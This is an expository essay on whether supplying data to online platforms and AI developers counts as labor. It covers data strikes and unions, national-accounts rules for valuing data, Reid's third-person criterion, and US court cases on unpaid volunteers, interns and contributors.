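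Jonker could answer that the record is still about her and can hurt her later, for instance if it shows an insurer that she drives too fast. That is a good reason to protect her, but privacy law already deals with this kind of harm, and having one's records exposed is different from having to obey a manager. He could also answer that most users return every day to a service that influences what they do there, rather than handing over a single record and leaving. This describes social network users well, but not the woman who wrote a bicycle repair guide in 2009 and never dealt with the company that later copied it.

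### Being labor and being treated as labor

An activity can be labor without warranting regulation as labor, and the reverse is also true. Looking after one's own children is labor by everyday standards, yet few countries regulate parents as workers. Jonker gives the example of activism, which may deserve to count as labor in the everyday sense but isn't ordinarily part of economic production. Conversely, tenants can bargain collectively with a landlord, though renting a flat isn't work.

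People who say that scrolling is labor imply that it has some of the priority of other work and deserves recognition and pay. A critic can answer by showing that it takes no effort. People who say only that it should be regulated like labor make a more modest claim, that like workers, users bargain from a weak position and that similar remedies would help. The critic then has to show that users' position is different or that something else would work better. A government could also adopt only some labor rules, such as letting users bargain collectively without requiring platforms to pay them a minimum wage or limit how long they scroll.

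Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, who proposed Data as Labor, sometimes rely on both claims. Their abstract recommends treating data "(at least partially) as labor", which suggests a choice about policy. But in Brookings they also appeal to the respectability and meaning that people get from their labor. Payment can't provide these things just because people bargain from a position like a worker's. People would have to see what they do as an achievement, and few are proud of their search clicks. Kim also conflates the two claims when he tells Miller that recognizing everyday digital activity as labor would let people demand "fairness and professional respect". A weak bargaining position is a good reason to demand fairness, but professional respect depends on doing work in the everyday sense, and most clicks don't qualify.

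Jonker's argument is open to the objection that it would also apply to tenants, who are in a weak bargaining position too. Jonker limits his conclusion to productive activities, which rules out renting a flat. He adds that interaction with a platform is certainly productive, but people who say that someone watching videos is only consuming them deny this. Bargaining power can help to decide how to regulate a productive activity, but it can't show that the activity is productive.

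### Data strikes and data unions

Researchers have tried to work out what would happen if users went on strike, as workers do. In *Data Strikes*, Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019) distinguish such a strike from a boycott. People who boycott a company act as consumers and stop buying from it or visiting its site, while people who strike act as laborers and stop supplying data. Someone can therefore strike while still buying from an online store, for example by using private browsing and leaving no ratings. This makes it easier for people who can't afford to shop elsewhere to take part.

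One study simulated two kinds of protest against recommender systems, which suggest films or products. In the simulated strikes, participants deleted their accounts and went on using the system as guests with no history. In the boycotts, they stopped using it altogether. Everyone else received recommendations from a system trained without the protesters' data. A strike of moderate size lowered accuracy to what the best systems achieved in 1999. A real strike could do more damage, because the simulation leaves out indirect effects, such as other customers leaving when the recommendations get worse. We can also learn little from it about products that need less data from their users.

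The strikers suffered most because they no longer received personal recommendations. Workers on strike similarly lose their wages, so this supports the idea that the service is partly a payment. But it means that a user who strikes to get better terms for everyone has to put up with a worse service, while people who don't join will benefit if she succeeds.

The main difficulty is the number of people needed. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* put it at 30% of Netflix's users, or about 55 million subscribers at the time. Vincent and his co-authors cite surveys in which between 28% and 35% of consumers in Europe and the United States had joined a boycott or deliberately bought from a company whose politics they liked, but those people were acting on many different causes and not all at once.

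Smaller protests do happen. Casilli (2018), in *Why Facebook users' "strikes" don't work (and how can we fix them)?*, mentions a 2009 users' strike over the terms of service of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and a 2015 revolt on Reddit. The Reddit revolt resembled a sympathy strike, since users disrupted the site to support an employee they thought it had wrongly dismissed.

Workers on strike withhold their future labor, but when users stop contributing, the company can go on using their old data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, but a company might delete the records and keep a model trained on them. *Data Leverage* calls this "data laundering". Regulators can prevent it, as the U.S. Federal Trade Commission did in 2021 when it made a company delete both its customers' photographs and the facial recognition models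 it had trained on them.

A small group may do better by giving its data to a competitor. Because the first data a system receives improves it most, about 20% of a service's users could bring a rival to around 80% of the best performance possible with data from all the users. Ordinary unions have no close equivalent, because welders who leave one car company for another can't also weld for the first, while people can give a rival a copy of their data and keep using the original service. The group may still fail to change the original company's behavior, since the rival also needs money and has to persuade customers to switch.

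A data union would organize such actions and negotiate for its members. Jonker notes that one already exists in the Netherlands. He thinks a union would need enough committed members to make its threats believable, and laws that stop companies from using withdrawn data. Vincent and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that it would also need some idea of what the data is worth to judge offers. Kim and Vincent, in the abstract reprinted by The Living Library, expect such tools to give users only "modest forms of bargaining power".

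Paid data workers are also organizing. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports on Data Workers United, a new initiative that aims to connect data workers around the world and support them in labor disputes. These workers don't need Jonker's comparison, because they do work in the everyday sense and depend on it for their income. A data union and a union of data workers could want different things. For example, users might want a company to collect less data, which could leave the workers with less labeling to do.

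Jonker compares data unions and strikes with several other remedies. His main question is whether each would improve users' bargaining position.

- A data trust is an independent body that manages a collection of data for the people it is about. It could refuse access to companies that misuse the data, but it looks after the data already in its care and may have less influence over how a platform treats people in the future.
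- Personal ownership would give each user something to sell. A single owner is as dispensable as a single user, however, and Jonker expects most people to sell or give away their rights, which would leave them roughly where they are now.
- Making platforms share data, or breaking them up, would increase competition. Jonker grants that this might lead to better terms, but he argues that even a small platform can ignore one user's departure. This is truer of her data than of her custom, since each visitor who leaves also takes some advertising revenue with her, and smaller companies might compete for that by offering more privacy.
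- A universal basic income would avoid the problem of working out who contributed what. But the state would have to collect the money and pay it out, and platforms could go on setting the same terms.

Jonker admits that these comparisons are partly speculative and that the choice of remedy depends on how each would work in practice. He favors unions and strikes because he thinks users' main problem is their lack of bargaining power. Someone who objects to the data collection itself, as Zuboff does, has less reason to want unions and strikes.

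## How economic statistics separate production from consumption

To calculate GDP, official statisticians have to decide which activities count as production, including whether a person watching videos is producing anything or only consuming them. They call the line between production and everything else the production boundary.

### Whether someone else could do it

In *Economics of Household Production* (1934), the American economist Margaret Reid proposed the best-known test for separating production from consumption. She wanted to count unpaid housework as production without counting everything else people do at home, so she defined an activity as productive if it "might be delegated to a paid worker". Economists now call this the third-person criterion. Under this test, cooking dinner is production even if a family member does it for free, because the family could hire someone to cook,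 while eating dinner is consumption because nobody can hire someone to eat for them.

The criterion doesn't depend on pay, effort or enjoyment. Cooking a meal is production whether or not the cook enjoys it. The criterion also distinguishes Jonker's two players of *Call of Duty*. Johan's team could hire another professional to take his place in a tournament, but Joti couldn't unwind by paying someone else to play.

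The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labor, uses a similar idea in its statistical definition of work, which the 19th International Conference of Labour Statisticians adopted in 2013. Work is any activity that people of any sex and age perform "to produce goods or to provide services", whether for others or for their own use. The definition excludes:

- "activities not involving the production of goods or services", such as begging and stealing
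- "self-care", such as personal grooming and hygiene
- "activities that cannot be performed by another person on one's own behalf", such as sleeping, learning and recreation

The last exclusion is Reid's criterion. The exclusion of self-care is a separate convention, because Reid's criterion would not exclude it: a woman who cuts her own hair could have paid a hairdresser. Work in this sense also covers much more than employment, which the ILO defines as work for pay or profit. It includes volunteering and looking after one's own children. A data contributor could therefore be working by the ILO's definition without being owed a wage.

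Countries calculate GDP according to the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international standard. The SNA's general production boundary is close to the line Reid drew, but statisticians use a narrower one for GDP. According to CISStat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, the narrower boundary includes everything people and organizations supply to others, goods households make for themselves, and the housing homeowners provide for themselves. It excludes most other services that households provide for themselves. If someone grows tomatoes and cooks them for her own dinner, GDP includes the tomatoes but not the cooking, although she could have paid someone else to do either.

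Another convention excludes from production any "knowledge-capturing products" that households make for their own use. Such products, including recordings and databases, store information that people can consult repeatedly. Family photographs kept on a home computer are therefore excluded, but if the family posts them for strangers to see, that reason for excluding them no longer applies.

### Labels, tastes and traffic reports

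Drawing boxes around bicycles passes Reid's test easily, because another worker on the platform could label the same picture and the company would get almost the same boxes. Picking out traffic lights to buy a ticket passes too, since companies pay people on labeling platforms for the same task.

Having one's tastes recorded fails the test of whether someone else could be paid to do it instead. Suppose a film service wants to know which films a subscriber likes. If she pays her neighbor to watch a film in her place, she misses the film, and the service learns what the neighbor likes. A subscriber who watches the film herself is only enjoying it, which is recreation.

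The driver in case 4 is harder to classify. The map company can use a report from any phone moving along the road, so somebody else could supply it. If she took a taxi, the taxi driver's phone would send much the same report. But she does nothing to supply the report beyond driving home. Driving home is itself productive by Reid's criterion, because a taxi driver could do it for her, though she produces only a ride for herself.

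Searching is similar. The professor who types keywords into a search engine could ask a research assistant to do it, so by Reid's criterion the search is part of her research. Reid didn't design the criterion to determine whether the professor also produces something for the search company. She was thinking of cooking and cleaning, where it is obvious what the product is and who benefits. A search click serves both the searcher and the company, so one has to apply the criterion separately to what each gets.

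The company's benefit from a click also depends on how it uses the click. To rank results for everybody, it needs clicks from a great many people, but any large group will do, so one searcher's clicks are easy to replace. To predict what this particular searcher will want tomorrow, it needs her own clicks, which nobody else can supply. The criterion therefore gives some support to calling the click production when it is used to rank results for everybody, but not when it is used to predict what she wants, where she often gets part of the benefit herself through better results.

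### How alike the substitute has to be

Whether someone else could do something depends on how similar the result has to be. Writing a novel is production even though nobody else could have written that particular novel, because a publisher could pay another novelist for a different book. If a different book is similar enough, perhaps a different person's film ratings are too. The film service could then pay the neighbor for her ratings instead of the subscriber's, and having one's tastes recorded would pass the test after all.

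One reply is to ask whom the activity is for. The novelist writes for readers, who can turn to another novelist, whereas the subscriber watches the film for herself, and nobody else can do that for her. This reply classifies watching the film as consumption, but it assumes that she isn't also watching for the service's benefit, which supporters of Data as Labor dispute.

On a forum, a plumber might explain how to fix a leaking valve, and a patient might describe being treated for a rare illness. Any competent plumber could have written the first post. The patient could hire someone to write up her account, but nobody else could supply the memories. The plumber's post is easier to delegate, so it fits Reid's criterion better, but an AI developer may find the patient's account more valuable because there are so few like it.

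Feminist economists have criticized the criterion for other reasons. Cynthia Wood (1997) argued in *Feminist Economics* that it makes the market the standard for what counts as economic activity, and that it reflects conditions in rich countries, where people can buy most services. For example, comforting a grieving friend helps the friend a great deal, but it is hard to imagine a paid stranger doing it equally well. The statistics may therefore leave out a useful activity because no good commercial version of it exists.

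Reid partly avoids this objection by asking whether someone might pay for the activity, not whether anyone does. By her test, picking out traffic lights in photographs was already productive before any company offered money for it. But people judge what might be sold partly by what they have already seen for sale, and before labeling platforms existed, few would have thought of picking out traffic lights as a job. The same could happen with behavioral data if companies began to pay for more of it, so the absence of a market today is weak evidence that no activity behind the data could be production.

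### Data as a product of companies

Statisticians have moved the boundary for data. Under the 2008 edition of the SNA, they valued a company's own database at the cost of putting data into the right format, and left out the cost of acquiring or producing the data. They thought of data as information that exists even before anyone records it, and they wanted to avoid counting knowledge itself as capital. As a result, the same database was worth more in the accounts if the company sold it than if the company kept it, because the sale price would include the value of the information.

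The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts counts data as something companies and other organizations produce. The UN Economic and Social Council adopted the edition without a vote on June 10, 2025 (UN Economic and Social Council, *System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025). A draft of Eurostat and the IMF's *Handbook on measuring data in the System of National Accounts*, a guide for statisticians applying the new edition, reproduces its definition of data as "information content that is produced by accessing and observing phenomena" and by recording and storing elements of them digitally. Data must also provide an economic benefit when someone uses it in production. Earlier drafts of the definition also included "organizing". The UN Statistics Division's *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records the proposal to delete the word because organizing relates to databases,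 not data.

Like the definition by Li and colleagues, this one requires a digital record and some economic use for it. But Li and colleagues look at what the contributor does, while the statisticians look at what the organization that makes the record does.

The difference comes from the idea of observable phenomena. ISWGNA's *Recording of data in the National Accounts* (2023), a guidance note by the working group of international organizations that oversees the SNA, defines an observable phenomenon as "a fact or situation whose characteristics or attributes may be recorded". A driver's trip home is one example. Once the map company has stored her position and speed, it has data. Statisticians treat the trip as an input that nobody produced, much as they treat wild fish in the sea. Production takes place when a company catches the fish.

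According to ISWGNA, the producer of data is the unit that collects, records, organizes and stores it. That unit, not the people the data describes, is also the first owner. When the group consulted countries about the note, 48 of 50 respondents agreed that data is a result of production and belongs inside the production boundary, though this doesn't show how many of them had considered the position of the people observed.

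When a company does pay those people, the IMF's draft chapter *Digitalisation* bases the statistical treatment on what the payment is for.

| What the person does | How the accounts treat it |
|---|---|
| Agrees to data collection and receives no money | Not production, so not a service |
| Agrees to data collection and receives money for the permission | The payment is rent |
| Receives money for specific actions that help to collect or record the data | The person supplies a service |

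If the map company pays a driver $5 a month to leave her location switched on, the payment is rent, but if it pays her to press a button whenever she passes an accident, she is selling a service. The drafters thought such payments to platform users were too rare to be worth distinguishing in practice. They were not referring to people a company hires to label pictures or write sample answers, whose work the accounts have always counted.

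Rent is normally what people receive for the use of something they own, such as land. But the drafters added that permission to collect data shouldn't be taken to mean that the company gains access to an asset. *Digitalisation*, a United Nations version of the same draft, explains that privacy rights are not an asset that can appear on a balance sheet. So the accounts treat the $5 a driver accepts as income from property, but they don't record any property that it comes from. ISWGNA describes leaving out any asset behind the payment as a pragmatic choice, because it would be hard to define and value.

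This treatment gives little support to either side of the economists' dispute. Supporters of Data as Labor want payments for data to be wages, but the accounts treat payments for permission as rent. Supporters of data ownership want people to have an asset they can license, but the accounts don't record one.

### Paid work on data

The rules for paid staff are closer to everyday ideas of work. To estimate how much data an economy produces, statisticians must decide which occupations produce it. Eurostat and the IMF recommend including an occupation if its tasks add value to data and the worker does them "in a proactive and calculated manner". A clerk who interviews people for a survey meets this standard. A supermarket cashier probably doesn't, because she scans items to serve customers, even though the till records each one.

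By the same standard, when the employee in case 8 types an email while her employer records her keystrokes, the engineer who set up the recording produces the data, not the employee. The chatbot user in case 7 comes closer to meeting the standard, even though she isn't anyone's employee, because she types in the correct tax deadline on purpose. Eurostat and the IMF also count spending to improve the quality of existing data as spending on data production, and correcting an error improves quality. Her correction is missing from the estimates mainly because it cost the company nothing.

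Statisticians value most data by what it costs to produce because companies rarely sell it. They multiply the wages of workers who produce data by the share of time those workers spend on it, then add a markup for other inputs, wear on equipment, and a return on capital. Suppose a map company employs ten engineers at $150,000 each, and they spend 40% of their time producing data. That time costs the company $600,000 in wages. If the output of similar firms is typically twice their wage bill, statisticians would value the data at $1.2 million.

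The million drivers who send the reports add nothing to this figure. If the company paid each of them $1 for permission, then under the draft chapter, that $1 million would count as part of the cost of producing the data. The same traffic reports would be worth about $2.2 million in the accounts, though the map would be no better. The official value of data therefore depends partly on whether the people it comes from can get paid, so a low value is poor evidence that they contribute little.

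### What users give for free services

GDP includes the cost of free online services indirectly. An advertiser pays the search company and recovers the money through the prices of its own products, so the people who buy those products pay for everyone's searches. The accounts don't record that households use a search engine or that they supply anything to it.

A task team of statisticians proposed a satellite account to make this visible without changing GDP. Countries can publish this supplementary account alongside their main ones. ISWGNA's *Guidance Note on Recording and Valuing “Free” Digital Products* (2022) sets out three options.

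The team first had to decide which free products to cover. It left out broadcast television and radio because households contribute only by waiting passively through the advertisements. It added that advertising may work on a population as a whole, but nobody can say that it worked on a particular viewer, so there is no transaction with her. Smythe, by contrast, thought television viewers worked for advertisers. The team included online services that collect data because households give these services something of value for use in production.

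A transaction in the SNA requires mutual agreement. The team assumed that a household agrees by using the service, even if it doesn't know everything the company will do with the data. This assumption favors the companies, since people readily click through cookie notices.

The three options use the same example of a household, a platform and an advertiser. The platform builds software worth $150 and a database worth $60. It offers the household search or social media services worth $20 and spends another $15 on staff who record and process what the household does. It sells $275 of advertising to the advertiser, whose product costs the household $300. GDP is $510, which is the $210 of software and database plus the $300 product. The $15 spent on staff creates no asset under the 2008 rules.

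Option 1 separates the $20 of free services from the price of the advertised product, which falls to $280. The total doesn't change, since households already paid for the services when they bought the product.

Option 2 adds a data asset worth $25, of which $15 is the staff cost and $10 is half the cost of the free services. Option 2 includes that half because the platform provides the services partly to observe people. ISWGNA illustrates this with a mobile game that takes $20 of labor to make, half of it spent on the parts that collect data. The player consumes $10 worth of game, and the company uses the other $10 to get its data.

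Option 3 adds user-generated content, such as posts and photographs. The household uses $5 of the free services to make content worth $5, and the platform uses the content to produce data.

| | Current rules | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household consumption | $300 | $300 | $290 | $285 |
| Platform's data asset | None | None | $25 | $30 |
| Content the household produces | None | None | None | $5 |
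| Value the household adds | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| GDP | $510 | $510 | $525 | $525 |

In options 2 and 3, the household consumes less than it paid for. To balance the accounts, the team added an invented payment from the household to the platform, of $10 in option 2 and $15 in option 3. The team called this payment a transfer, which in the SNA means something that one party gives without getting anything back. The accounts therefore treat the right to observe the household as a gift to the platform.

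The team recommended option 3, the only one in which households produce anything. Households still add no value under this option, because value added is what a producer makes minus what it uses up, and here that is $5 of content minus $5 of services. The content is worth exactly $5 because the team valued it at cost and counted nothing for the household's time. If the team had counted an hour spent writing the posts at the $20 it would have cost to hire someone, the content would be worth $25 and the household would add $20. ISWGNA allows for households to add some value, but the extra entries would offset one another.

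Leaving out unpaid time is defensible in an account meant to avoid large guesses. But the resulting zero comes from the method of valuation, so it is not evidence that people who post online add nothing.

### Barter and four prices

In national accounts, barter is an exchange of goods or services without money, and statisticians have to estimate the value of each side. The task team treated the swap of user content for free services as barter. Nakamura and others (2017) and Soloveichik (2020) went further and described households as bartering their attention for advertising-funded content, while Heys (2020) described them as bartering personal data. The team did not agree to treat attention or personal data as something that households produce and exchange.

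The compromise roughly follows Reid's criterion, since a platform could pay someone else to write posts or take photographs but not to have a particular user's tastes. The compromise leaves out people who have no account with the company. The woman who put her bicycle repair guide on her own website in 2009 got no free service from the AI developer that copied it, so she made no trade that the satellite account could record.

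Even where there is a trade, its value is uncertain. ISWGNA lists four possibilities:

- what it costs the platform to produce the free services
- what the household thinks the services are worth
- the lowest price at which the household would let the platform observe it
- what being able to observe the household is worth to the platform

The team reasoned that a rational platform keeps spending on services until their cost equals the value of the access it gets, and that a household keeps using them until the benefit equals what it gives up by being observed. This relates the two values within each party, but it gives no reason to think that the platform's figures match the household's.

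The equalities also apply only to the last bit of use. Suppose a woman would pay $300 a year for a search engine and would want $10 for her search records. She will use it because she gains far more than she gives up. If the company spends $20 to provide the service, the trade could be valued at $10, $20 or $300. The team would start with the $20 cost because companies keep accounts of what they spend. That is a sensible choice for statistics, but it doesn't help to judge whether the service is adequate pay for her records.

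### Two estimates of the value of data

Trials of the new method in five countries produced small figures. ISWGNA reports the following:

| Country | Year | Data assets as a share of GDP | Change in that year's GDP growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2017 | 3.0% | −0.012 |
| Australia | 2016 | 2.9% | +0.016 |
| Canada | 2018 | 1.9% | −0.037 |
| India | 2019 | 1.0% | 0.000 |
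| United States | 2020 | 0.8% | +0.047 |

Growth hardly changes because the value of data rises at roughly the same rate as the rest of the economy. If counting data raises GDP by 2% in both of two consecutive years, the growth rate between them stays the same.

Rachel Soloveichik, an economist at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, roughly estimated the value of free data in the United States at $6.6 trillion in 2017, about a third of that year's GDP. The 0.8% in the table is about $170 billion, so her estimate is almost 40 times as large.

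The two figures are estimates of different things. The smaller one is what organizations spend to record and process data. The larger one covers data that people get without paying for it, which a count of spending leaves out. In a roughly similar way, the cost of fencing a field can be tiny compared with the value of the field, and neither figure is a reason to correct the other.

Neither figure shows what contributors are owed. The spending estimate would stay low even if users did most of the work for free. The larger estimate is rough, and a high value for the data wouldn't show that it came from anyone's labor, just as a field's value doesn't show that somebody made it. But a high value would undermine the claim that the data people hand over is unimportant.

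Other researchers also think that costs understate the value of data. In *Valuing Data*, Tim Sargent and Laura Denniston compare how statistical agencies in Canada, the Netherlands and the United States value data. They consider methods based on income or market prices better, but expect them to be difficult to use. *Enterprise Value and the Value of Data* similarly argues that spending on data doesn't reflect the large profits that companies earn by using it well. But those profits may partly come from clever engineers or a lack of competitors, so they would also be a poor measure of users' contribution.

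### Whether the people observed are also working

The statistical line is a good guide to what counts as consumption. A person who watches a video gets something out of it that nobody else could get for her, and recording her viewing doesn't change that. Without some such limit, every hour would count as work, as in Smythe's 24-hour working day, and production would have no consumption left to serve. The line also fits the fact that a behavior is of little use to a company until somebody has built a system to record it.

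The comparison with fishing is a weaker guide to who makes data, because it assumes that the phenomena existed before anyone tried to record them. That is true of a person's height or her route to work, but less true of a click on a search result. The searcher could click on the fourth result only because the company had put it there, and ISWGNA itself describes platforms that present stimuli to users and observe how their behavior changes. If the data comes out of an interaction, as Jonker argues, the company does more than record what was already there. Its part in creating the behavior strengthens its claim to be a producer, but the same reasoning makes it harder to treat the searcher as just a source of observations.

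Online content fits this division worst. A plumber who answers a forum question about a leaking valve makes something for other people to use. By the usual rules, a service to others belongs inside the production boundary, but the accounts don't show this one because no money changed hands. When an AI developer's crawler copies the answer, the developer's spending on the crawler counts toward the value of its data, but the plumber's time doesn't. If the developer licenses a newspaper's articles, the payment counts. The difference reflects the newspaper's ability to charge for access and has little to do with how much work went into the text.

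In the SNA, the producer is the unit that controls the production process and employs labor in it. A car company produces cars, and its welders supply labor. Similarly, a data worker who draws boxes around bicycles supplies labor but is not the producer of the dataset. So the rule that the people observed are not the producers of data doesn't imply that they supply no labor.

The stronger argument against calling them workers is the separate judgment that agreeing to be observed is not a service. This is convincing for the driver, who does nothing for the map company except leave an app running. It doesn't apply to the chatbot user, because she also corrects the tax deadline. Companies hire people to check chatbots' answers, so somebody else could have been paid to make the same correction, and Reid's criterion therefore favors counting it as production. It is still uncertain whether she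 made the correction for the developer, for later users, or only to get a better answer for herself.

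## Voluntary participation and unpaid work

A volunteer who serves soup at a shelter does what a paid kitchen hand could do, so by Reid's third-person criterion she is producing something. But hardly anyone would say the shelter owes her a wage. The criterion separates production from consumption, but separating volunteers and hobbyists from people who are working without pay requires another test. Such a test would help classify the chatbot user who corrects a tax deadline, and would help even more with people who spend several hours a week running an online forum.

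### Five possible tests

Enjoyment is an unreliable way to tell volunteers and hobbyists from workers. A concert pianist can love every performance and still expect her fee, and a volunteer who scrubs a shelter's toilets may dislike every minute.

Whether people expect pay seems a more promising way to tell volunteers from workers, since a worker has an obvious complaint if her employer promised wages and kept them. The difficulty is that those who benefit from the work can shape what people expect. If every restaurant in a town stopped paying new waiters for their first month, new waiters would soon stop expecting the money, though they would be doing the same work.

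Freedom to stop doesn't reliably distinguish volunteers from paid workers. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk may abandon a task at any point, while a member of a volunteer lifeboat crew can't leave in the middle of a rescue. The consequences of stopping may matter more. The Mechanical Turk worker may be unable to pay a bill, and a forum moderator may lose touch with her friends.

An activity can mainly benefit someone else without being work. A woman who volunteers to serve soup at a shelter may be admirable because the guests gain far more from it than she does, but that doesn't make her an employee.

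Taking direction from someone else doesn't reliably distinguish work from voluntary activity, even though employers direct their staff and hobbyists do as they like. Volunteers at a shelter have a schedule and a supervisor, and a novelist may work for three years without instructions from anyone.

American courts have used nearly all of these considerations when interpreting the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 law that sets the federal minimum wage. The act covers employees, whom it defines as people employed by an employer. Its definition of "employ" includes "to suffer or permit to work", which could cover almost anyone who does something useful on another person's premises.

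### Trainees, associates and interns

The Supreme Court case *Walling v. Portland Terminal Co.* (1947) concerned people training to be railroad brakemen. A trainee spent seven or eight days with a yard crew, first watching and then doing some of the work under close supervision. The railroad paid trainees nothing until October 1943, when it agreed with the union that, for the rest of the war, those who qualified would afterward receive $4 for each day of training.

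Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the trainees were not employees. The Act did not cover a person who, without expecting pay, worked "solely for his personal purpose or pleasure" in someone else's activities, even if the other person ran them for profit. Otherwise, he reasoned, students would be employees of their schools. Black relied on findings that the trainees displaced no regular staff, sometimes slowed the work down, and gave the railroad no "immediate advantage".

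Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but would have based it on the industry's long-standing custom and both sides' good-faith understanding. That would be a poor rule for online contributions. If Posner is right that companies benefit from a custom in which users don't think of themselves as workers, the rule would make that same custom a reason not to treat them as workers.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Tony and Susan Alamo Foundation et al. v. Secretary of Labor* (1985) concerned people who insisted that they were volunteers. The foundation, a religious charity, earned most of its income from ordinary businesses, including gas stations, hog farms and a motel. About 300 "associates", most of them former addicts or criminals, staffed these businesses and received food, clothing and shelter but no cash. When the government sued on their behalf for the minimum wage, associates testified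 against it. One said the thought of compensation was "totally vexing to my soul", though she also said of the benefits that "we went out and we worked for them".

The Court held unanimously that the associates were employees. It looked at the "economic reality" and gave little weight to what they called themselves. They had depended entirely on the foundation, some for years, and the food and shelter were wages in another form.

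This gives some support to Posner and Weyl's idea that free services are a wage in kind. But the associates got their benefits in exchange for working, whereas Facebook doesn't shut out users who stop posting. Former associates testified that the foundation barred them from the cafeteria when they missed work, even if they were sick.

The Court also gave two reasons for not letting people opt out of the law's protection. An employer with more bargaining power could pressure its workers into testifying that they had volunteered. A business whose workers had opted out could also undercut its competitors, which would push down wages for people who had never volunteered. This second argument doesn't depend on how the associates felt, and it applies to data as well. A company that gets labels free from website visitors has less reason to hire data workers, even if the visitors provide the labels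 willingly.

The Court did not expect its ruling to affect volunteers who drive the elderly to church or serve church suppers. It noted that the Labor Department considers several factors when deciding whether someone is really a volunteer, including whether they receive benefits from those they serve, whether the activity takes less than full time, and whether people typically volunteer for that kind of service.

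Later, unpaid interns on the film *Black Swan* argued that the question was whether the employer gained an immediate advantage from their work, as in the brakemen's case. According to Courthouse News, the Department of Labor supported them and had a six-part test based on the brakemen's case. Honrubia, in a note for a New York University law journal, calls this test "all-or-nothing". The federal appeals court in New York rejected the test. According to Justia's summary of *Glatt v. Fox Searchlight Pictures* (2015), the judges instead asked whether the intern or the employer was the "primary beneficiary" of the relationship, and sent the case back to the lower court.

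The U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #71* (2018) has since adopted the seven factors that the court proposed:

- whether both sides understand that there will be no pay
- whether the intern receives training like that of a school
- whether the internship is part of a course or earns academic credit
- whether it fits the academic calendar
- whether it ends when the intern stops learning
- whether the intern's work adds to that of paid staff or displaces it
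- whether both sides understand that no job will follow

No single factor settles a case, and employers have considerable latitude. In *Wang v. The Hearst Corporation* (Jacobs, 2017), five former interns at Hearst's magazines lost even though some of their work was regularly done by paid employees. They had also complained that they mastered most of their tasks within a couple of weeks and then kept repeating them. Judge Jacobs wrote, "It is no longer a problem that an intern was useful or productive."

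The interns had also argued that their agreement to work unpaid should count for little, because workers can't sign away their rights under the Act. Jacobs answered that students had applied to programs openly described as unpaid, which made abuse less likely. That answer is reasonable for a student who spends a summer at a fashion magazine and has other ways to get by, but it would be weak for the Alamo associates, who had also understood the terms.

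The primary-beneficiary test can't define labor in general. A waiter who badly needs a job may gain more from it than the restaurant gains from him, and the restaurant still has to pay him. The comparison makes sense only when someone gets a benefit other than wages, such as an education. Four of the test's seven factors are entirely about education, including course credit, which a forum moderator doesn't receive.

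The Department of Labor also recognizes volunteers for public agencies and for nonprofit organizations with religious, charitable, civic or humanitarian purposes. The Wikipedia editor fits this exception because a charity runs the site. The exception doesn't cover people who give their time to a for-profit company. They can lawfully go unpaid only if they fall outside the definition of an employee, as the brakemen did.

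### People who volunteered for companies

AOL's chat room hosts, whose complaint opens Terranova's essay, volunteered for a profitable company. AOL trained them, expected them to work scheduled shifts and file reports, and gave them free or cheaper accounts in return. They resembled the Alamo associates more than hobbyists, although presumably few depended on AOL for a living. Former hosts sued in 1999, in *Hallissey v. America Online*, and AOL eventually settled for $15 million, so the court never gave a final ruling on whether they had been employees.

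In *Tasini v. AOL, Inc* (Koeltl, 2012), Jonathan Tasini and four other bloggers sued AOL, which had bought the Huffington Post in 2011 for about $315 million. Tasini said he had written 216 articles for the site without pay, as Courthouse News reported. The bloggers' main claim was unjust enrichment, a principle under which someone who has gained unfairly at another's expense may have to give up the gain. They did not ask for wages. In WNYC Studios' *Unpaid Contributors Sue HuffPost*, Tasini said writers could seek payment later even if nobody had promised them a particular sum. The writers' brief, *Tasini v. Huffington Opposition to MTD* (2011), cites *Tom Sawyer*, whose hero gets other boys to whitewash a fence for him.

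Judge Koeltl dismissed the lawsuit by unpaid Huffington Post contributors. According to Balasubramani's *Lawsuit From Huffington Post Unpaid Contributors Gets the Boot* (2012), both sides agreed that the site had made clear from the beginning that it would not pay. The Unruly of Law (2012), a law blog, quotes Koeltl as writing that the plaintiffs "went into the arrangement with eyes wide open".

The bloggers lost because of what they had expected, but the associates' expectations had not decided their case, because the two claims were of different kinds. Unjust enrichment is about whether a bargain was fair to the people who made it, and people can accept a bad bargain. The minimum wage also protects other workers, so an individual can't give it up. Writing 216 articles can still count as work despite the ruling. Newspapers pay for the same thing, and Tasini's complaint was that he should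 have had a share of the money. The bloggers got a large audience in return, which makes the arrangement look more like a trade than a gift.

Yelp's reviewers did claim that they were employees, but they lost too. The judge applied the economic reality test in the ruling, which *Does Yelp have to pay people who submit reviews* quotes.

### The second word

A lawsuit over reCAPTCHA concerned a version that used words instead of pictures. Gabriela Rojas-Lozano of Massachusetts had to type two words when she opened a Gmail account in August 2014. According to the complaint, as summarized in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google, Inc* (Corley, 2016), Google was turning scanned books, newspapers and photographs into text, partly for paying customers such as the *New York Times*, but its software could not read some of the words. ReCAPTCHA showed each visitor one word that Google already knew and one that the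 software had failed to read.

The known word tested whether the visitor was human, and the unknown word had no security purpose. Google showed the unknown word to more visitors until their answers agreed, then corrected its text.

Rojas-Lozano argued that Google had got free labor from her without telling her, and that California had a public policy that people should be paid for their work. Judge Corley dismissed the case without leave to amend. The deception claims failed mainly because Rojas-Lozano had not said she would have acted differently if she had known. Rojas-Lozano's lawyer admitted at the hearing that he had never asked her. Corley thought it defied common sense that anyone would give up a free email account to avoid typing one word.

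Corley also ruled that Google's profit was not the same as a loss to the user. California's wage law protected employees, and Rojas-Lozano had never been one. Corley found nothing to suggest that a reasonable consumer would expect to be paid for a few seconds of typing. She cited a 1946 Supreme Court decision that lets employers disregard a few seconds or minutes of work beyond scheduled hours.

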